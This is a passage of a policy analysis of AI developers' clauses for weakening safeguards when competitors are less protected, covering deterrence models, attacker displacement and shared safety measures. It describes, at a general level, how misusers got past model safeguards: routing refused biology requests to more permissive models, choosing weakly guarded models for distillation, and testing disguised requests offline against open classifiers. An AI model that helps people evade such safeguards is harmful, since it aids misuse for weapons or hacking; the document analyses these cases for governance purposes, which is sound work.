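Four other companies had less developed versions in October 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but kept a provision allowing it to lower its security level for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. It also wrote that some protections have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them.

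This is quite a good argument when the risk is theft of weights. A thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally good one is free to download, and extra guards around A's copy would not change that. The European Union's code of practice seems to let companies make this comparison with open models when they decide on security. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the code allows the same for filters and refusals.

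Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the comparison part of deciding whether a model is dangerous. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon asked whether it gives "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools. If C's model has already been released, A's similar model may seem to add nothing and never reach the threshold at which safeguards become necessary. A would then never have added those safeguards, so it would not have to announce that it had weakened them.

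Meta's wording went furthest. A model met its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If Meta and C release equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker who uses one could have used the other. Read literally, the definition therefore makes neither model critical, even though the attack would have been impossible if neither had been released. Meta may well apply the definition more sensibly, but it didn't explain how.

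Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, and by the end of April 2025 the other five companies had adopted some version of the comparison. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in their first frameworks, so this doesn't show that they became less careful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, had published earlier frameworks without it.

### The case for conditional safeguards

Anthropic defends its new policy on the grounds that the public cares about the total danger from AI, which no single company controls. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research and to influence what happens. In July 2026 Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

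The argument can be written as a condition. Let R be the yearly risk from everyone else's models, m the risk that A adds by staying at the frontier, and s the fraction by which A's research, example and lobbying reduce R. A makes the world safer by staying if

s × R > m

If R is 10 in 10,000 and m is 1 in 10,000, A has to reduce the risk from other companies' models by more than 10%. A single good method for removing knowledge of weapons from models might achieve this if competitors adopted it. But Anthropic's policy doesn't give a figure for s, and every company has a motive to think its own s is large. If B would have done the same research without A, A reduces the risk by less than it thinks.

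This is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to pause, and against security measures so expensive that the developer falls behind. It is a poor argument for switching off a biology filter, because A can keep the filter and stay at the frontier, getting the full benefit of s with a smaller m. The argument would justify dropping the filter only if the filter were so expensive that A could not stay at the frontier while running it.

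Safeguards can require a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring of internal training and tests with its most capable models used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and it ran the monitoring anyway. But a filter that blocks some dangerous answers and frustrates some biologists does not usually determine whether a developer can compete. Anthropic's policy is consistent with this, since it keeps the chemical and biological protections unconditional and makes the more burdensome delays conditional.

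The companies have also found that they can tolerate some delay. OpenAI said its September pause came at "real competitive cost". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. Six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause that Anthropic worries about, and Anthropic's argument is stronger for longer delays. But these cases count against the idea that a developer can never risk being more careful than its competitors.

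A simpler defence of OpenAI's kind of clause is that if a safeguard no longer makes anyone safer, the company could spend the money on something that does. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable. They also think companies may fear a competitive disadvantage, although this concern appears in none of the frameworks, and quote Holden Karnofsky, an advocate of tying safeguards to capabilities, on the "high-stakes, global technology race". Biologists sometimes argue similarly that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk. But strict regulation of those laboratories keeps the existing risk tolerable, and nobody has established that the existing risk from C's model is tolerable.

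### What A would have to know

GovAI's brief, by Williams and colleagues, breaks the decision into three judgements. A has to determine that C's model has passed the danger threshold, that C lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening A's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

Developers find it hard to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. C's model is harder for A to judge, because A may have to rely on promotional claims, which C has every reason to exaggerate, or on test results that aren't comparable with A's. If A overestimates C's model, A may drop its filter in response to a danger that doesn't exist yet.

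A could also underestimate C's safeguards, since it can't see C's account checks or monitoring from outside. Different methods can achieve the same protection, so the absence of a filter like A's is weak evidence that C is less protected. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards, so they would struggle to judge whose are better.

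If A has a 90% chance of getting each of the three judgements right, and the errors are independent, it gets all of them right 73% of the time. At 80% each, that falls to 51%. Some mistakes would be safe, because they would lead A to keep a filter it could have dropped. But a company hoping to save money will look hardest for reasons to drop the filter, which makes dangerous mistakes more likely. Having many competitors to choose from may also increase the risk. If A examines eight well-protected competitors and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging each one dangerous and unguarded, it will find at least one false reason to weaken its safeguards 57% of the time.

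Even when C is both dangerous and unguarded, a developer can weaken its own safeguards without changing the total risk of misuse only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues give three and doubt that any of them holds.

Attackers must know about C's model, unlike the terrorist in the earlier example, who goes to A because A is famous. They must also be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues call both conditions questionable. Switching between two chatbots may take a minute, but moving from a chatbot to an open-weight model can require computing equipment and some skill. Someone who already uses A's service for other work may never bother to switch.

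The remaining condition is that an attacker gains nothing from using both models, which they think is unlikely. For example, A's model might be better at planning and C's at explaining why an experiment failed, so the two together could help someone whom neither could help alone. A would then be giving the attacker an ability that C's model lacked. Testing the two models separately would not detect this.

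Williams and colleagues argue more from plausibility than from records of real attackers, so their doubts don't prove that a clause could never be used properly. An attacker who knows every model, can run any of them and needs only one would satisfy all three conditions. But A needs the conditions to hold for nearly everyone who might attempt an attack, and if they hold only for most, it has to decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase. OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful", and Anthropic didn't define "small" in the policy that used it.

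### A race to the bottom

Even if A's conclusions about C are all correct, the clause could cause trouble once other companies start to use it. If one developer drops its safeguards, its competitors might follow to avoid being at a disadvantage, and the least responsible company would set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and think it is possible unless a government steps in.

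OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor is meant to keep developers from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards, and in one respect it works. If A and B both have OpenAI's clause and A lowers its protection to just above B's, B can't cite A as a reason to lower its own, because A is still better protected. Two companies that follow the rule therefore can't keep undercutting each other. They could if the clause let a developer weaken its safeguards whenever a competitor's were weaker, without requiring it to stay ahead of that competitor.

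The promise gives much less protection against C. In the example where A and B had 8 units of protection and C had 2, both could drop to 2.1 and still be "more protective". If C then fell to 1, they could fall to 1.1. The clause sets no minimum margin. It also isn't obvious how to compare a company that has a better filter with one that has better account checks, so A has some freedom to choose the comparison that suits it.

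The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase ought to stop A from dropping to 2.1. Staying above C adds little if A judges that condition honestly, and it won't make up for a bad judgment.

The events of 2026 don't look much like a race to the bottom. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes longer safety checks and a model the company held back. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. But these are the company's own accounts, and like its pauses in training, they are weak evidence that it would keep its biology filter if a competitor dropped its own.

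### Many small increases

Standards could also slip without any dramatic collapse. Suppose A makes a change that raises the total risk by 5%, which it considers too small to matter. B measures its own change against the new total and adds another 5%, and other companies do the same. After ten such decisions the risk is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times what it was at the start, an increase of 63%. With five companies each making two such decisions a year, this would take one year. Williams and colleagues compare it to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. The calculation assumes that nobody improves a safeguard in the meantime, which is too pessimistic, but it doesn't require anyone to lie or to make a mistake. Every company could be right that its own change was small.

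Staying more protective than C doesn't prevent this, because each of the ten decisions could leave the company that made it safer than C and the total would still rise by 63%. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge each change publicly would help more, because an outsider could add the changes up. Anthropic's duty to report absolute risk would also help more, if the estimates are good enough to show a gradual rise. But a 5% increase would be very hard to detect when nobody can estimate the risk to within a factor of two.

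A fixed baseline deals with the problem more directly. Suppose every change is compared with the risk at the start, and the total increase may not exceed 10%. A's first change is allowed because it brings the total increase to 5%. B's change would bring it to 10.25%, so B can't make it. Under the moving baseline, B's change counted as only a 5% increase and looked as harmless as A's.

Both companies already use fixed baselines for some purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet the law in California and the European Union, measures how much a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. C cannot change either baseline by releasing unguarded models,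 so A's model will still count as dangerous if it gives attackers help they couldn't have got in the baseline year.

But these baselines are used to determine whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, not how strong the safeguards have to be. OpenAI could find that a model gives novices far more help than the tools of 2021 did, and then use the marginal-risk clause in its other framework to weaken that model's safeguards. The newer framework says OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, which should limit how far it can use the clause, although OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable.

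A fixed baseline also becomes less useful for choosing between safeguards as it gets older. If anyone can download a model that explains how to grow a virus, a comparison with 2021 will correctly show that the world has become more dangerous. But A can't use that comparison to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on its own filter or on better DNA screening, because the answer depends on what attackers can do today. A can use today's world to decide where to spend the money and the 2021 baseline to check whether the total danger is still tolerable. Using today's world for both would be a mistake, because every release by C would then make A's safeguards look less necessary.

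The limit also has to cover all developers together. If ten companies are each allowed to add 10% to the 2021 risk and each uses half of that allowance, every company stays within its limit but the total risk is 50% above the 2021 level. A can't prevent this by reading only its own reports. Somebody has to collect the estimates from all ten companies, including C, and be able to tell the next company that none of the allowance is left.

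## Do attackers move to the least protected model, and can developers deter them together?

GovAI's researchers doubted that every attacker would know about developer C's unguarded model and could easily switch to it, but they had few records of real attackers. There are better records of terrorists and ordinary criminals. Researchers call it displacement when an attacker moves to another target, method or model after somebody protects the first one.

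### Metal detectors at airports

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackers took far fewer planes over the next three years. The economist William Landes published this finding in 1978, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. But a group that can no longer get a gun onto a plane can still take hostages elsewhere, and a count of hijackings won't include those attacks.

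Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for those other attacks in quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They estimated how six policies had affected several kinds of attack. Their method predicts each kind of attack from the recent history of all of them, so it can detect whether a policy against hijackings changes the number of kidnappings. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but terrorists carried out more assassinations, kidnappings and "barricade missions", in which they seize a building and hold the people inside. Enders estimated that other attacks needing similar planning replaced hijackings about one for one.

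Other studies weakly support the same conclusion. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes a meta-analysis in which tighter airport security was associated with about 6.8 more non-hijacking attacks per period. The total number of attacks did not change by a statistically significant amount, but terrorist attacks are so rare and irregular that a moderate fall could have gone undetected. Public Safety Canada, the country's security ministry, summarises a systematic review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

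The number of attacks also doesn't measure how bad each one is. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but the harm to people was greater. Developer A would make a similar mistake if it judged its filter by the number of dangerous requests it blocked, because some senders may have given up and others may have got a better answer from C.

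Ordinary crime seems to move less. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of practical measures against crime, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had shifted, for instance to a neighbouring street or a different kind of theft, and it had in 26% of them. In 27% the benefits had spread, so that crime also fell where nobody had added protection. Only 13 of the studies allowed a fuller assessment, and in those the measures usually prevented more crime than they displaced.

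It's hard to say which of these records is the better guide to catastrophic misuse. A burglar who finds a new lock can give up for the night, but someone planning mass murder is probably more determined and can easily try another chatbot, so the hijackers seem the closer match. However, the hijackers' organisations already knew how to kidnap and shoot people, while an amateur who needs a chatbot's help to make a pathogen may have few other ways of doing harm.

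### Stopping attacks or stopping attackers

Sandler separates defensive measures against terrorism from proactive ones. Defensive measures, such as metal detectors, make a target harder to attack. Proactive measures go after the attackers, for example by infiltrating a group, freezing its money or arresting its members.

Guarding targets and breaking up terrorist groups create opposite incentives. A country that guards its own embassies may push attacks onto other countries' embassies. Each country then has a reason to spend more than its neighbours, and together they can spend too much, like the players in the weakest-target game. A country that breaks up a terrorist group protects everyone the group might have attacked, so each country would prefer that another did it.

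A's filter is a defensive measure. Hiring investigators who identify a would-be poisoner and give the police enough evidence for an arrest is a proactive one, and it protects the public from whatever the poisoner would have done with C's model. Suppose the investigation costs 3 and is worth 2 to each of the three developers. Together they would gain 6, but none would pay for it alone. A developer deciding where it can rely on others should therefore expect them to do too little of this work, even if every company has a good filter.

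Governments have tried to solve this problem by treaty. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism, although metal detectors did reduce hijackings. They argue that governments have an incentive to renege on joint efforts. Developers that promised to pursue attackers together would have the same incentive, and it would be stronger when money is short, because investigators' salaries are easy to cut.

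### How malicious users choose models

AI companies' threat reports are the closest thing to a record of how attackers behave. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In a few of them, users switched models because of safeguards.

The clearest case is a platform that let dozens of life scientists covertly use AI models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic began to investigate after its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing work that could make a virus more dangerous. The platform's developers had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. They returned within days of Anthropic banning their accounts, and later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic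 doesn't say that the scientists meant any harm.

This weakens GovAI's doubt that attackers would know which model is badly protected. The platform's customers didn't need to know, because its developers had tested the models for them, and one such middleman can serve many users.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, is the other case of moving between companies. It was trying to copy the hacking abilities of American models by training its own model on their answers, a practice called distillation. It gave up on Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. They weighed protection against ability rather than choosing the least protected model they could find, since they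 would have gained little from copying a model without much hacking ability.

A third user, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, moved to a weaker model from the same developer. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. The safeguard still achieved something, because the researcher ended up with a worse assistant. The case is also a warning for A's managers, who worry about C's model and may forget that A still sells its own older models.

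Other users combined models from several providers for reasons unrelated to safeguards. An app studio used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles, a small model from another provider to suggest replies, and a third model to make pictures. In October 2025, OpenAI described a Russian propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. A month later, Google reported that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had built malware that sent queries to Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Because malicious users can combine models, a developer can't judge the danger only by what its own model will do.

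Many users stayed with Claude even when its safeguards got in their way. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. A group in Yemen working on guided rockets had many of its requests blocked and kept submitting new ones. Criminals also steal and resell access to Claude, and one gang sold customers cheap access to a different model that it passed off as Claude. That fraud depends on people wanting Claude in particular. If attackers simply went to the least protected model, there would be no market for stolen access to a model that bans them.

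None of this evidence shows what share of dangerous people would switch, which A needs to know. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. It also benefits commercially if competitors' safeguards look worse. And a company sees only the people who used its model and got caught. That limits even Anthropic's separate study of a large sample, the 832 accounts it banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

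The resulting error could be large. Suppose 90 of 100 attackers go straight to C and 10 try A. A catches 5 of the 10, and 4 of those open new accounts with A. Anyone relying on A's records would infer that four in five attackers stay despite its safeguards, when nine in ten never tried A. Reports can also overstate how often attackers switch, because investigators are more likely to write up a user with an elaborate system for switching models than one who gave up after a refusal.

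The cases show that some users switch models because of safeguards, while others keep returning to the better-protected model. So A can't assume either that everyone it blocks has given up or that its filter merely redirects people to C.

### How long a closed model's safeguards matter

Attackers who switch to a less protected model do the most damage when it is nearly as capable as the one they left. Open-weight models are the main concern because users can remove their safety controls (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

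In 2026, SaferAI, the French non-profit that graded the safety frameworks, tested one of these, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability.

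The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a slightly better result. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did, and would help develop software exploits. The two organisations used different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The difference in results matters mainly for people who use Z.ai's own service.

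CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier, and that in hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, another closed model, released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, cites an analysis in which the research group Epoch AI puts the lag in general ability at four months.

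The lag limits how long A's safeguards can keep an ability away from informed attackers. When A releases a model with a new dangerous ability, everyone who wants that ability has to get past A's filter. Once an open-weight model can do the same thing, the filter stops only people who can't or don't switch to that model. A's safeguards are therefore most useful for abilities that models have gained in the last few months.

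A shorter lag does not necessarily make safeguards matter less, because models may also be improving faster. The middle of AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5. But if models now improve one and a half times as fast as they did in 2025, they gain slightly more ability in 5.5 months than they did in 8 months then. A's filter would keep as much dangerous ability from attackers as before, but for less time. Two closed models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did show some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed since it began testing.

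How defenders use those months matters as much as how many they get. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this head start had ended, because Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get around with techniques that failed against protected Claude models.

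A five-month head start is worth much less in biology than in software. A software company can fix a flaw and send users the repair within days, though some are slow to install it. Nobody can protect people from a new pathogen that quickly. The first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, which was unusually fast. A filter on dangerous biology questions mostly delays the danger, and it reduces the eventual harm only if somebody uses the delay to build defences such as DNA screening or stocks of protective equipment.

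Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was short, but it shows that a developer of open-weight models can also decide that a release is risky.

An average lag can hide big differences between models and tasks. In July 2026, American and British government testers gave another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, 41 tasks in exploiting software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off. This suggests that A's hacking safeguards were still blocking access to a capability that informed attackers couldn't easily get elsewhere. GLM-5.3 appeared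 weeks later, so A would have to repeat the comparison with every major release.

### Deterring an attacker who has a choice

Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial, which persuades attackers that they will probably fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades them that they will suffer for trying. A's filter contributes to denial, and A's monitoring contributes to punishment if it leads to an arrest.

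Suppose an attacker values a successful attack at 100 and would lose 100 if caught. If a model offers a chance of success *s* and a chance of detection *d*, the expected value of using it is

100s − 100d

Developer A's model gives the attacker a 0.05 chance of success and a 0.5 chance of detection, so the attacker expects to lose 45. Developer C's model gives a 0.6 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of detection, so the attacker expects to gain 50. If A's were the only model, the attacker would not attack. With C's available, the attacker uses C's, and A's safeguards make no difference to the decision until C also deters the attacker. C could do this by raising the chance of detection above 0.6, cutting the chance of success below 0.1, or improving both, for example to a 0.3 chance of success and a slightly higher chance of detection.

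So an informed attacker is deterred only if every available model has a negative expected value, as the weakest-link rule implies. Other attackers, such as the random and persistent ones from the earlier example, are easier to deter. Suppose developer B's model has the same figures as A's. The persistent attacker, who commits to trying all three models, now incurs the penalty if any of them detects the attempt.

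| Attacker | Expected value with A and B strong, C weak | Expected value if A drops to C's level |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | +50 | +50 |
| Persistent | −13.6 | +25.3 |
| Random | −13.3 | +18.3 |

When A and B both have strong safeguards, the persistent attacker has a 0.639 chance of success but a 0.775 chance of detection, because trying more models gives it more chances to get caught. If A drops its safeguards, the chance of success rises to 0.848 and the chance of detection falls to 0.595, which makes the attack worth trying. The same happens with the random attacker. Neither A nor B could have deterred these attackers on its own, so this is a case of shared deterrence, in which several developers jointly create the risk that discourages an attacker.

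The figures assume that the models' successes and detections are independent, and they leave out attackers who stop as soon as one model helps. They also assume that attackers know roughly how likely they are to succeed or be caught. Developers can inform them by publicising the people they catch, preferably without pointing out which competitor catches nobody. Even with these qualifications, A's monitoring can deter someone who would otherwise have used C. A's managers would miss this if they thought only about the informed attacker.

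The penalty is the weakest assumption in the example. Anthropic shared its findings with the authorities in many of its cases, but often all it could do alone was ban the accounts, and the operators of the biology platform returned within days. If the penalty for detection is 1 instead of 100, using A's model has an expected value of +4.5. A model that lets through only one attempt in twenty is then still worth trying, and the attacker can try again next week. A ban is a weak punishment, but monitoring that leads to one still has some value because it makes misuse slower and more annoying.

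Some attackers also want success too badly for punishment to work. If a successful attack is worth 1,000 to someone, an attempt using A's model has an expected value of zero, so A can't deter anyone who values success more than that. C couldn't deter such a person even by detecting every attempt, because a 0.6 chance of gaining 1,000 far outweighs a certain loss of 100. Someone who expects to die in the attack may not care about prison.

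Detection is more useful if it comes early enough to stop the attack. The attacker then gains only by succeeding without being caught, and the expected value becomes

100s(1 − d) − 100d

C now has to detect only 37.5% of attackers, instead of 60%, to deter someone who values success at 100. To deter someone who values it at 1,000, C would need to detect about 86%, which is demanding but possible. A and B might therefore do more good by helping C spot dangerous users quickly than by slightly improving their own detection. But the investigators' problem applies here too, because A and B would each rather the other paid for that help.

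### When the attacker runs the model at home

All these calculations assume that the developer can see what its users are doing. If C publishes its weights and the attacker runs a private copy, C's chance of detecting the attacker falls to zero. The attacker's expected value from using the model then rises from +50 to +60, and C can't reduce it by hiring more investigators.

Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem when a consultant used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped the design work but did not affect the system already in use.

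Police can still catch people who use private models, because an attack requires more than using a model. Someone making a pathogen has to buy equipment and materials, find somewhere to work and perhaps recruit helpers. Any of these steps can alert police, for example through a suspicious order or an informant. The attacker's computer may also hold a record of the conversations, which can help convict the attacker but not prevent the attack. In the example, police would deter the attacker by catching more than 60% of such people after the attack, or more than 37.5% before it.

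Longer sentences could lower the chance of being caught needed to deter an attacker. If the penalty were 200, a 30% chance would be enough even when the arrest came after the attack. But criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence, so doubling a prison term probably wouldn't double its deterrent effect.

Hackers often work from another country, which makes arrest less likely. Anthropic linked one of its cases to Russian state espionage, and Russia is very unlikely to arrest people for spying on its behalf. Governments can punish a state in other ways, such as sanctions, but they first have to identify it and then agree to act. Developers have almost no way to punish a hacker who is protected by their own government and has a private copy of a capable model. Power grid and hospital operators can still make the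 attack fail by fixing their software beforehand.

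## What can developers pool, and what do pools leave uncovered?

Hospitals can fix a software flaw before a hacker exploits it only if someone has found the flaw and told them. Some AI developers now work together to find and report such flaws, and they also exchange warnings, tests and filters. A still has to do some work of its own for every pooled safeguard in the table.

| Pooled safeguard | Who supplies it | Who benefits | What A must still do alone |
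|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of threats and weaknesses | Members of the Frontier Model Forum | Other members and their users | Check its own model for the weakness and fix it |
| Information on banned users | The developer that caught them | Developers they try next | Investigate each person and recognise them under a new name |
| Joint tests | Developers testing one another's models | The developers and anyone who reads the results | Fix the problems and test newer models |
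| Open safety classifiers | Whoever trains and publishes them | Any developer, including C | Set the rules, run the classifier and act on what it flags |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic's model and its partners' engineers | Everyone who uses the repaired software | Confirm flaws, write repairs and install them |

### Warnings and banned accounts

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in models and safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that very few details about how the sharing works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often members send warnings or how quickly anyone acts on them.

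Say developer A discovers that its filter misses dangerous questions written as fiction. It warns developer B, which still has to test whether its own filter has the same weakness and retrain it if so. Developer C isn't in the pool, so it doesn't get the warning. An informed attacker was going to use C's model anyway, so the warning mainly hinders people who pick a model at random or try several. A could warn C too, even if C never sends a warning back. But the warning also reveals how to get past a filter, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

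In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation, the kind of copying that Z.ai attempted with Claude. Distillation helps competitors take customers from the company whose model they copy, so each of the three has a commercial reason to contribute. A member that reports a new way of extracting dangerous biology answers from a model gets much less in return, so the companies' cooperation against distillation is weak evidence that they will share information about weapons misuse as freely.

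A government pool could reach more organisations. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators.

Social media companies already share information about banned users through Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 by the Tech Coalition, an industry group. Members exchange details such as the email addresses and usernames of accounts that broke their rules against child sexual abuse. In a pilot, Meta removed more than 10,000 accounts and pages after following up web addresses that the file-hosting company Mega had shared with members. AI developers could use a similar system against people who keep opening new accounts, such as the operators of the biology platform.

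A list of suspicious AI users would include many innocent people, though. Suppose A has 10 million users, of whom 100 are dangerous, and its monitoring catches 90 of the 100 but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. A's list then has about 10,090 names on it, and fewer than 1 in 100 of them are dangerous. If B bans everyone on the list, thousands of innocent people, such as biologists and novelists, lose a second service because of A's mistakes. The Tech Coalition tells its members to treat shared information as a clue and investigate for themselves. B would have to do the same, and it would also have to verify its users' identities, or a banned person could return with a new email address.

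### Tests, filters and repairs

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons, more readily than Claude models or OpenAI's o3 did. OpenAI found that Claude models were worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their rules. Each company learned something its own tests might have missed, from a rival with little reason to understate problems.

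Both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to make the tests possible. The results are therefore evidence of how the models behaved, but much weaker evidence of whether an ordinary customer could have got the same answers past the filters. Both companies had also released newer models by the time they published. A developer that wants to rely on such tests would need them to cover the whole service and to be repeated for every important release.

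Openly released classifiers come closer to a safeguard that C could just install. In 2023 Meta released the first version of Llama Guard, a model that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges each message against a policy the developer has written. C could download either one without paying for the research behind it. It would still have to write a good policy on biology, pay for the computing, and decide what to do about users whose questions keep getting flagged. OpenAI also warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of examples of one problem can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. To train one, C would have to collect those examples or get them from someone else.

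Publishing a classifier also helps attackers. They can run it on their own computers and try as many ways to disguise a harmful request as they like, without any developer noticing or banning them. Even if only one disguise in a thousand works, an attacker who tries several thousand will probably find one that does. The same attacker would have to use an account that A can close to test disguises against A's private filter. A can benefit from adding an open classifier to its own filter, but would probably be unwise to use it as a replacement.

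Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a consortium called Project Glasswing. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, and the Linux Foundation, whose members' software runs on much of the internet. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. When the partners repair a widely used program, even a hospital that has never heard of the project benefits, so Glasswing is more like the army in alliance theory than A's filter is.

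But a hospital benefits only after it installs the repair. When Anthropic announced the project, it said more than 99% of the flaws its model had found were still unrepaired. When a model finds thousands of flaws, the volunteers who maintain free software can receive more reports than they can check. The project also doesn't address pathogens, and its partners can't repair a power station's old control system if the manufacturer no longer writes updates for it.

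### How older pools have performed

For well over a decade, technology companies have shared databases used to detect child-abuse images. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a numerical fingerprint that stays much the same when somebody resizes or recolours it. A company can compare uploads with fingerprints of images that investigators have identified, without keeping the images.

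Companies with access to the same fingerprints can differ in how thoroughly they search for matches. American law requires them to report the abuse material they find, but not to look for it. In 2023 Meta's services made more than 30 million reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, and Apple made 267. The comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, because Apple doesn't run a social network and many of Meta's reports concern copies of the same images. Still, anyone who assumed that Apple was searching as thoroughly as Meta because both could use the databases would have been badly wrong. A could make the same mistake by assuming that C makes full use of an open classifier because it is available to C.

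Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar database for terrorist material in 2016. In March 2019, a gunman broadcast his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. People kept altering the video to avoid detection, and Facebook had to add the fingerprints of more than 800 visibly different versions to the shared database. This helped smaller companies that could never have found all those versions themselves. Still, of the 1.5 million copies Facebook removed in the first 24 hours, 300,000 had already appeared on the site.

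Fingerprints work because people share the same picture repeatedly, but attackers can reword a dangerous question to a chatbot in many ways, so a database of known questions would catch very little. AI developers need to share examples that help others train better filters, which takes each recipient more work than adding a fingerprint to a list.

Cyber threat-sharing centres are the closest precedent for the Forum's scheme. American banks set one up in 1999, and other industries followed. In 2016 the Department of Homeland Security began to exchange technical warnings automatically with companies and other governments. By 2018 about 190 organisations outside the federal government were connected to the system, but only six were sending anything back, according to the news site Nextgov. Despite its many members, the pool depended heavily on one federal agency. The department's inspector general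 later found that the number of warnings fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because that agency had stopped contributing.

### Members who take without giving

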